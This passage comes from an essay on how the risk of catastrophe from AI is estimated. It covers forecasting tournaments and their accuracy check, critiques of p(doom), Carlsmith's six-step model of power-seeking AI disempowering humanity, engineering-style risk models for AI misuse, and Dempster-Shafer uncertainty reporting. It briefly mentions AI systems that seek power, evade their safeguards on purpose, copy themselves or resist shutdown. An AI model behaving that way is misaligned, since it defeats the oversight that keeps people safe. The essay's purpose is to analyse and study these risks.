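The tournament's organizers also asked 912 college graduates from the general public their questions. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2 per cent from AI and 5 per cent from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the experts and the superforecasters.

The organizers then asked the same group to estimate the risks again, this time as "1 in X", on a form that listed the probabilities of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and for extinction from any cause to 1 in 15 million. The estimate for AI had been 2 per cent, or 1 in 50, so the new one was 600,000 times smaller, although nobody had given the group any new information about AI.

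titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain guess to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. The effect could work in both directions. A list of freak accidents may pull answers down, but a request for a percentage may pull them up, because people rarely use percentages for anything less likely than 1 in 100. The two sets of answers cannot both be about right, so at least one is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

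Karger's team changed the format and the examples together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. In a follow-up, they removed the least likely examples, and several people picked the lowest number still on the list. Karger isn't sure whether those people had no feeling for small probabilities or had no other way to say "extremely unlikely". In an interview at about that time, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of disaster at about 15 per cent, which would have placed her among the more worried of the tournament's experts.

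When Karger spoke in 2024, his team had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute guessed, in a personal comment on the announcement, that it would affect them less, because experts often have settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect could still be large. If the format moved the experts' median only a thousandth as much as the public's, the experts' median would still fall from 3 per cent to 0.005 per cent.

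### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions concerned AI systems' scores on well-known tests. The institute looked up what probability each group had given to the result that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
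|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate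 on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, the typical participant did no better than two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that trends would continue. Many of the questions suited these rules because they asked about quantities that change slowly or about unlikely events that did not happen.

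The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the various dangers by 2100. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, with correlations all close to zero, so the comparison did not show whose view of extinction to trust.

The superforecasters' failure to foresee AI's progress is still some reason to doubt their low estimates of the danger, which partly depended on slow progress. In the tournament, the 78 of them who also answered a later survey gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median chance of 0.225 per cent. In the survey, they gave it 1 per cent on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimate, but by their own figures only to about 1 per cent. On the same assumption, the AI experts who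 answered the survey went from 2 to 6 per cent. The two groups disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do, which results on a mathematics benchmark can't settle.

### The case against using these estimates in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a harsher conclusion in 2024, before the accuracy check. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic of an estimate, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

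One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, but extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. Another is to calculate from a tested theory. This can work even for a disaster that no human has witnessed, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to calculate how often large ones should occur, and physicists can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because the unknowns are technical progress and how governments will respond to it.

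Even plentiful data may not help outside physics. titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, in which attacks become less frequent in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the death of everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover death tolls only up to the thousands, and the trend has to be extended to billions. If it bends down very slightly beyond the data, the estimate becomes a thousand times smaller.

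The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament participants' written reasons and found ordinary speculation, such as that AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. They found no special knowledge that would make these hunches better than anybody else's. A good record on elections wouldn't make them more credible either, just as nobody would prepare for aliens to land next year because a forecaster with a perfect record on elections predicted it.

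They also make a mathematical argument, which compares two forecasters who are asked about many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Both know every probability exactly, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. This affects only one event in a hundred, and it barely worsens her score on those. A 95 per cent chance of detecting that she is the worse forecaster would require about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. They conclude that no track record can reveal a habit of exaggerating remote dangers.

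This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the mix of questions. If we asked her only about events with a probability of one in a million, she would expect about ten out of every thousand to happen. If she were right, the chance of seeing none in a thousand independent cases would be about 1 in 23,000, so a single such test would reveal her exaggeration. Karger's colleagues have begun similar experiments, using rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. These can show whether somebody exaggerates small probabilities in general, but not whether that person exaggerates the probability of an AI catastrophe, where the objection about reference classes still holds.

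Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI danger are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that the common logarithmic scoring rule, which imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. In a footnote, they make the milder claim that the rule rewards people for reporting their average. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million should report about 0.5 per cent. That figure correctly reflects their uncertainty, so the scoring rule has not inflated it.

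Besides their statistical argument, they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, officials who want to forbid companies to release their models openly must be able to justify this to the people who would lose by it, and a forecaster's estimate of 3 per cent is not enough. They do not object to private companies using such forecasts, or to governments using forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects. They would prefer policymakers who insist on an estimate of extinction risk to use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because past research found that domain experts forecast less well. The 2025 check weakens that advice, since the two groups were similarly accurate overall and the experts were more accurate on AI.

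### Unreliability cuts both ways

A defender of forecasting can answer, much as a follower of Friedman would, that officials who avoid numbers still rely on estimates. Karger makes a similar point about US congressional hearings, where speakers assume the danger from AI is large enough to matter but seldom say how large they think it is.

Changes in a forecast can also be useful, because they show that informed opinion is shifting and roughly when. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. Their estimate rose to 45 per cent by late January and reached 70 per cent on 11 February, while newspapers carried confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. However, invasions are a familiar kind of event, satellites can photograph the troops, and the forecasters had their answer within three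 months. With AI, a rising estimate would show that forecasters had become more worried, but it might take decades to learn whether they were right to be.

It is more useful to know which events would change people's estimates. The sceptics in the 22-person study said they would multiply theirs by ten if AI were found to copy itself and resist shutdown. A government can watch for such a finding without deciding whether their starting estimate of 0.1 per cent was sensible.

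A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different difficulty. The essay ends by calling restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase" existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know which policies would raise it. The essay also recommends policies that would help even if the danger is negligible. By the same reasoning, the commenter suggested, a government should want policies that would help even if the danger is high.

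Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a defensible view about when a state may use force, but it does not make the danger smaller, and the people who would suffer a catastrophe have not consented to it either. Unreliable estimates therefore weaken the case for confident reassurance as much as the case for drastic restrictions.

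Another reader pointed out that a single p(doom) doesn't show how much intervention would change the risk, which is what policymakers most need to know. With an asteroid, one can estimate the chance of impact if nobody acts, and then how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it and companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business. A forecaster who says 3 per cent has already assumed some amount of safety work and regulation without stating how much. If the forecaster expects governments to act, a low figure doesn't show that action is unnecessary.

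### Why waiting does not settle it

It might seem that time will decide between the optimists and the pessimists. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over a century at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent, and both think the danger is the same every year. If R is the risk over the century, the probability of getting through the first ten years safely is:

P(ten safe years) = (1 − R)^(10/100)

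The probability of getting through a decade without a catastrophe is 0.990 for the pessimist (0.9 to the power of 0.1) and 0.999 for the optimist (0.99 to the power of 0.1). Both expect to get through the decade, so doing so proves neither wrong. An observer who began by giving the two views equal credence would then favour the optimist by 50.2 per cent to 49.8. After a century without a catastrophe, the optimist's share would still be only 52.4 per cent.

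Reaching 2100 safely would also do little to settle the wider disagreement in the 22-person study. Someone who began equally divided between the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's 20 per cent would then be about 55.5 per cent confident in the sceptics' estimate. A catastrophe would shift that person's confidence much further towards the concerned group, but there might be no one left to observe it.

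Assuming a constant yearly danger also tends to overstate how much we can learn by waiting. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come with systems far more capable than today's. On their view, safe years before those systems exist are to be expected, and are almost no evidence about how dangerous the later systems will be.

Waiting does bring other kinds of evidence, such as results from tests of dangerous abilities. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. The answers will show which group is better at forecasting AI five to eight years ahead, but we still won't know whether that skill extends to forecasting extinction.

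## Can the probability be calculated from a model of how the harm would happen?

Track records can't show whose p(doom) is right, but engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster without them. They work out how the accident would happen, find a probability for each step, and combine the probabilities. Several people have tried to do the same for AI. How much to trust the result depends mostly on where each step's probability comes from.

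### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will take power from humanity and so cause an existential catastrophe. He divides this outcome into steps and gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
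|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
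| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the total to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent but did not change the figures for the six steps.

Small changes to the probabilities of the steps make a large difference to the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps and treating the last one as certain gives about 13 per cent. Subtracting ten points from each of the first five and leaving the last one alone gives 1.8 per cent, about a seventh as much. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures of his own, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. He adds that his best guess moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and on what he has been thinking about.

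All six figures are credences. For the third step, Carlsmith expected it to be hard to give a powerful AI system exactly the right goals, but he also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anybody released them. Those are sensible reasons to avoid a figure near 0 or 100 per cent, but they don't favour his 40 per cent over 25 or 60. He offers the numbers mainly so that people can see where they disagree with him, and they serve that purpose well.

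Since 2021, AI has progressed faster than many forecasters expected, which affects the first two steps most directly. If those steps were certain, Carlsmith's other four figures would multiply to 9.9 per cent. A much higher total would require different figures for how hard alignment is and how people respond when it fails, and AI systems' test scores are a poor guide to either.

### What a chain of steps leaves out

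Carlsmith's product covers only disasters that pass through all six steps, and he points out that a catastrophe could skip some of them. A researcher might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a company might release one by accident. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out disasters in which AI doesn't seek power, for example because it obeys the wrong people. He therefore regards the product as a lower bound, although that holds only if the six figures are not too high.

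Long chains may also push estimates down because people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent. If an analyst splits each step in two and again gives every step 90 per cent, the total falls to 28 per cent, even though the scenario is the same.

People may also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating Carlsmith's fifth step requires picturing a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, even though everyone had reasons to prevent it. In that world, a complete loss of control would be less surprising than it seems today.

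Carlsmith tried to check for these effects by cutting his argument from six steps to three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to his original answer. The match is weak evidence, because he already knew that answer and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in six steps. He also defends long chains because a short one can hide how many separate things have to go wrong.

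*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith biases people towards low estimates by listing what has to go wrong before there is a catastrophe. One could instead list what has to go right before humanity reaches lasting safety, a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Suppose that lasting safety requires five things, each with an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have gone well. The chance of reaching it is then only 33 per cent. The other 67 per cent includes futures in which humanity continues for decades with neither lasting safety nor catastrophe, but a person who began with this list would probably still not arrive at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

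### The average of many uncertain chains

The probability of each step is itself uncertain. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that a health economist entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charity, argues that people overestimate the danger because they ignore this uncertainty. The economist surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions were adapted from Carlsmith's steps, but they assumed that somebody builds artificial general intelligence and set no deadline for the catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives a probability of 18.7 per cent.

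The economist then created 5,000 imaginary respondents, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of whether alien civilizations exist. For each one, a computer picked a real person's answer to the first question at random, did the same for each remaining question, and multiplied the answers. Slightly more than half the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in 20 was 50 per cent or higher.

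Low results are common when probabilities are multiplied, because one low answer greatly reduces the product and no high answer can raise it. Four answers of 60 per cent and one of 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and adding a sixth answer of 100 per cent leaves the product unchanged.

Because the results are so uneven, different kinds of average give very different figures. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results is about 9.65 per cent, while the median is just under 3 per cent. The essay's headline figure of 1.6 per cent is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities much more influence than the ordinary mean does. For example, the ordinary mean of 50 per cent and 0.01 per cent is about 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 1 per cent.

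Someone who weighs expected costs should use the ordinary mean. Suppose a homeowner thinks it equally likely that a careful or a careless electrician wired her house. The chance of a fire in a year is 1 in 1,000 if he was careful and 1 in 10 if he was careless. Her overall chance of a fire is about 5 per cent, and she should use that figure to decide how much to pay for insurance. If she used the geometric mean, about 1 per cent, she would turn down insurance that is worth the price.

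The essay's own results show that 1.6 per cent is too low to be the overall probability. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is at least 50 per cent, that alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability. The geometric mean can be useful for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and it has done well in some tests, but averaging over the possibilities that one person considers open is a different task.

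The essay is right that the spread of results matters as well as the average. The woman should find out who wired her house, if she can, before she buys insurance, because a well-wired house needs nothing and a badly wired one needs new cables. The essay similarly recommends spending more to find out whether the danger from AI is high or low, since they call for different policies.

Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. One reader imagined an optimist who gives each of the six steps a probability of 10 per cent and a pessimist who gives each 99 per cent. Multiplying the steps gives one in a million for the optimist and 94 per cent for the pessimist, an average of 47 per cent. If a computer instead picks the answer for each step at random from one of the two, the average falls to 2.6 per cent. Most of the resulting sets of answers combine some of the optimist's with some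 of the pessimist's, a mix that neither person believes.

The survey showed a similar effect. When the economist multiplied each person's own answers, the mean was about 17.3 per cent, compared with 9.65 per cent when answers from different people were mixed. If the steps are independent, uncertainty about them does not by itself lower the mean, because the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The mean fell largely because mixing separated the high answers given by consistent pessimists. The essay concedes that its method works badly when the steps are correlated.

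### How engineers calculate a reactor accident

Engineers who assess nuclear plants also multiply the probabilities of steps, in a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forwards, depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes, joining them with "and" if all of them are needed and with "or" if any one is enough.

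Suppose that the main cooling pump in an invented plant stops once in 100 years. A backup pump takes over unless its generator fails to start, which happens 2 per cent of the time, or somebody has left a valve closed, which happens 1 per cent of the time. This small fault tree gives the backup about a 3 per cent chance of failing. If both pumps fail, the building around the reactor still contains the radiation nine times out of ten. The event tree therefore gives the yearly chance of a release as:

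1/100 × 3/100 × 1/10 = 3 in 100,000

The engineers can calculate the probability of this accident even if nobody has seen it, because they can count how often pumps, generators and valves of the same kind have failed in thousands of other places. Carlsmith had no comparable failure counts to work from.

The multiplication still assumes that the failures are independent. If a flood that comes once in 1,000 years would stop both pumps, the flood adds 10 in 100,000, more than three times the original total. An engineer who leaves it out gets a figure that looks precise but is far too low.

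According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Critics called the study's estimates overconfident. In 1978 a review group set up by the Commission supported the general method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening.

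Engineers later refined the method, and regulators in several industries adopted it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, written mostly by researchers at the organization SaferAI, compares five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and finds that people in all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. For example, a regulator can require a second cooling system no matter how reliable the first is supposed to be.

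### What general-purpose AI changes

A reactor consists of designed parts, such as valves, that engineers can test separately and whose failures they can count in thousands of other machines. Developers make an AI model by using data and computing power to adjust billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and they have no blueprint of the mechanisms that result. They can test the whole model, but it has no equivalent parts with a record of failures.

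Fault trees also require analysts to list possible failures in advance. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor, which does one job in one building, because people use the AI system for almost anything, often with access to the internet and other software. An analyst who listed possible failures in June 2026 might well have left out the attacks on real targets in AISI's July tests.

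Jackson and colleagues add that an AI system can fail without anyone noticing, because a wrong answer may look just like a right one. The system might also evade its safeguards on purpose, and criminals who use AI change their methods when a defence starts to work. Pumps do none of this, so an engineer can treat a pump's failure rate as fairly stable. With AI, both the system and the people around it may change before anyone has collected enough data.

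Assuming independence is even less safe for AI than for reactors. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a new AI model is equally likely to be good at all of them, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each, or bad at all of them, with a 10 per cent chance at each. Its average chance at each step is 50 per cent, so an analyst who assumes independence gives the whole attack a 12.5 per cent chance. The right answer is 36.5 per cent, the average of 72.9 per cent if the model is good and 0.1 per cent if it is bad. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as mixing the optimist's answers with the pessimist's.

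### Three attempts to adapt the method

A September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues draws on a workshop with 22 experts and describes three ways to model the risks of AI. Its authors include people who developed each method, so they are partly assessing their own work, though they are frank about the difficulties.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and her co-authors published a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI in 2025. Assessors start from the AI system's features, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects and the tools it can use, and from the parts of society it could affect, rather than from a list of known failures. They trace paths forwards from the features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would allow them. For a system connected to a hospital's computers, an assessor might ask what it could switch off, and then what it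 would need to switch off every ventilator at once.

The assessors place each harm in a band of risk and write down their assumptions. Working in both directions should help them overlook fewer harms, but it doesn't give them failure rates. The bands therefore still express their judgement, in a form that others can check and dispute.

SaferAI's method, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues set out in 2025, produces numerical estimates of risk. It is meant for AI risks in general, and SaferAI has applied it to cyberattacks. Analysts choose representative scenarios and use historical data to estimate how much harm each would cause without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI model with a given test score would change each figure. For example, an expert might learn that a model can solve certain hacking exercises and estimate how much more often criminals using it would get into a company's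 network.

Each estimate is entered into the model as a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to get a range for the total yearly damage. In its models of cyberattacks, SaferAI found that AI increased the expected harm across the types of attack it covered. In some cases AI made attackers more capable, while in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

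Good experts are scarce, so SaferAI also tried using language models as experts. Some studies have found that the models' estimates correlate well with human ones. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because AI systems are helping to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, and there is little outside evidence to check their estimates against.

In 2026, Jackson and other colleagues proposed a third approach that uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. It can represent steps that depend on one another, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues aim to turn vague limits such as "meaningful uplift" into probabilities that trigger a definite response.

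Suppose a developer must pause a release if the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year is above 2 per cent. Experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model gives attackers serious help. They put the yearly chance of such an attack at 5 per cent if it does and 1 per cent if it doesn't, which comes to 1.8 per cent overall. The model then does well on a hacking test, a result the experts would expect from 90 per cent of models that give serious help and 30 per cent of models that don't. This raises the chance that the model gives serious help to 43 per cent and the chance of an attack to 2.7 per cent, so the developer has to pause.

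If the experts had said 70 per cent instead of 30, the calculated chance of an attack would have been just under 2 per cent and the release would have gone ahead. The network handles the evidence consistently, but this decision depends on a guess about what a good test result means.

The arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly. An effect with three yes-or-no causes needs a table with eight rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to fill in most of those rows without data.

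### An invented ransomware model

A simple misuse model shows which numbers somebody could look up. In this invented example, criminals lock the computers of medium-sized factories and demand money to unlock them. The last column describes the evidence a real analyst might have.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 200 | 300 | Partial counts of known groups; the increase is a guess |
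| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 20 | Incident reports, which miss many failed attempts; the increase is a guess |
| Success rate | 5% | 8% | Incident reports; experiments could test part of the increase |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | Insurance claims and company reports, which may disagree; the increase is a guess |
| Expected damage each year | $200 million | $1.2 billion | The four inputs multiplied |

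Each input at most doubles, but together the increases make the damage six times as large. The uncertainties in the inputs multiply too. Suppose experts agree only that AI will multiply the number of groups by 1 to 2, attempts by 1 to 4, the success rate by 1 to 2.5, and damage per attack by 1 to 1.5. The expected damage with AI is then from $200 million to $6 billion a year.

A computer that draws the four increases independently will seldom draw four high or four low values together, so its results will cluster in the middle and look more certain than they should. If one very capable AI model would raise all four inputs at once, extreme results are more likely than these results indicate. An analyst can add the connections between inputs but must estimate each one, and the number of pairs that might be connected rises from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues report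 that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified.

The model can still help in choosing between defences. If AI companies could stop their systems from increasing the number of attempts, the expected damage would fall by $600 million a year. Cancelling AI's effect on the success rate would reduce it by $450 million, and the reduction would be $400 million for the number of groups and $240 million for the damage per attack. Another analyst might estimate half the total damage and still rank the four defences in the same order. The workshop report argues that this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

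### Checking a model of something that has not happened

In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, the EU asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. The deepest disagreement is about validation, or how to show that a model is accurate. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. No such records exist for an AI catastrophe, people seldom document near misses well, and waiting for a catastrophe to test the model would defeat its purpose.

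Even for cybercrime, checking is difficult because sources report very different figures for the damage from attacks, and databases usually don't record whether the attacker used AI. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, analysts will also have fewer recent attacks without AI to compare with, and may have to run experiments with volunteers to measure the difference AI makes.

The most promising partial answer comes from experiments in which researchers give some beginners access to an AI model, give others none, and set both groups the same hacking task. The difference in results shows how much the model helps with that task. If experts predict the result beforehand, the experiment also shows how far to trust their other guesses. But it measures only one input to the probability calculation, and does so under laboratory conditions. The volunteers don't face a defender who notices them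 and blocks their access, and the experiment can't show how many criminals would attempt the attack.

Analysts can also vary each input and see how the total changes. If doubling one guess hardly changes the total, the accuracy of that guess matters little. If the ranking of the defences changes whenever a different group of experts supplies the figures, that ranking is unreliable. These checks can expose a fragile model, but a stable model can still be wrong, as Carlsmith's would be if he gave the same mistaken figures every time.

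Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should use several models and compare them. Weather forecasters do this successfully by giving more weight to the models that have predicted best, but models of AI catastrophe have no track record to weight them by. Agreement between these models would be reassuring if different people had built them from different evidence, but less so if they all relied on the same few experts and hacking tests.

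A model with 50 steps may resemble a real attack more closely than one with five, but its answer may be less reliable if the extra 45 probabilities are guesses. Some participants therefore preferred simpler models that give only a rough order of magnitude. They also wanted modellers to record every assumption and the evidence for it, so that somebody would revise the figures when a stronger AI system or a new kind of attack appeared.

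Whether a model is good enough depends on the decision. A model that covers only some kinds of attack can help compare defences against those attacks, but it can't show that an AI system is safe enough to release, because the danger may come from attacks the model leaves out.

### Which harms get a probability

For ordinary cybercrime, these models can produce something close to a probability in the narrow sense, because the estimate can be checked against the next year's losses. The estimate of how much AI adds to the risk is less reliable. It is a measurement only where experiments or recorded attacks have replaced experts' guesses, and it goes out of date when better AI models appear. The approach does not extend to cascading failures, where the risk models' assumption of independence is least accurate.

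For an AI-assisted biological attack, the models yield probabilities only for the few steps that experiments can test. Multiplying a measured probability by a guessed one still produces a guess, but a more disciplined one than guessing a single figure for the whole attack. Estimating each step separately also shows what to measure next.

For loss of control, modelling how the harm would happen produces a structured opinion. Carlsmith's six steps, the four safeguards whose probabilities of failure Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne multiply, and the disasters imagined by Carpenter and colleagues all help people see where they disagree. They can't settle the disagreement, because no step that strongly affects the estimate has a measured failure rate.

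These methods work least well for slow social damage. Such damage has no single event to start a tree from, and its causes feed back into one another, as when people who distrust the news elect governments that fund less reliable news. Jackson and colleagues limit their report to catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, and leave out questions specific to job losses and biased algorithms.

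## How can uncertainty be reported without a single probability?

Carlsmith got his 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by multiplying six guesses, though it looks like the same kind of figure as the 1 in 37 chance of a roulette number. Defenders of credences say that people can always ask separately how much evidence supports a number, but a single figure doesn't include that information.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask them how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

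### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Three questions about the next roll sound alike but have different answers:

- **How strong is the evidence for a star?** One face in six certainly has one, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- **Could a star come up?** Two faces certainly have no star, but the other four might, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
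- **How likely is a star?** A third of the visible faces have one, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.

The real chance is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. The estimate of 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not would estimate 5/12. The Belief and the Plausibility are the same under both assumptions because they depend only on the visible faces.

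Belief and Plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002), a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, explains why engineers might want to use the theory. Suppose any of three components, A, B or C, could have caused a failure. An expert on A gives it a 0.3 probability of being the cause but knows nothing about B and C. If she divides the remaining 0.7 equally, she gives B and C 0.35 each, which is a precise claim about components she doesn't know. Dempster-Shafer theory lets her assign the 0.7 to "B or C" without dividing it between them.

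### Three numbers instead of one

Lohn proposes that each expert divide a total of 1 between certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), and write the result as a triplet, [C, N, I]. Belief in catastrophe is C. Plausibility is 1 − N, what remains after subtracting the evidence against catastrophe. The triplet for a star on the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. If there is no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability.

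C and N need not add up to 1. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80 per cent reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her testimony justifies a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but not a Belief of 0.2 in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, her testimony is not evidence either way. The triplet is therefore [0.8, 0, 0.2].

A p(doom) of 25 per cent can hide very different states of mind. One expert might mean that she knows all she needs to know and finds catastrophe only 25 per cent plausible ([0.25, 0.75, 0]). Another might mean that he has almost no evidence either way and can't rule catastrophe out ([0.001, 0.003, 0.996]). Lohn points out that these are different messages for a policymaker.

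He applies this to the 22-person study in which concerned participants began with a median estimate 250 times the sceptics'. The two groups could, in principle, have had exactly the same Belief:

| Group | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

On these invented figures, both groups find the case for catastrophe equally weak. They disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't claim that the participants thought this. He infers from the arguments each group found persuasive that their Beliefs did differ, though nobody asked the participants the questions that would have settled it.

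### From three numbers back to one

The probabilities in that table come from a formula in one of Lohn's footnotes:

probability = C / (C + N)

It leaves out the ignorance and compares only the evidence for and against. For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3, which is the share of visible faces with a star.

The formula fails when all the evidence is on one side. Lohn suggests that an analyst might record an expert who is 20 per cent certain of catastrophe as [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The formula converts that triplet to a probability of 1, as if the expert were sure of catastrophe, although the expert has only a little evidence for it, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. The result would be the same if C were only 0.0001. The formula also fails for an expert who knows nothing, whose triplet is [0, 0, 1], because it divides zero by zero.

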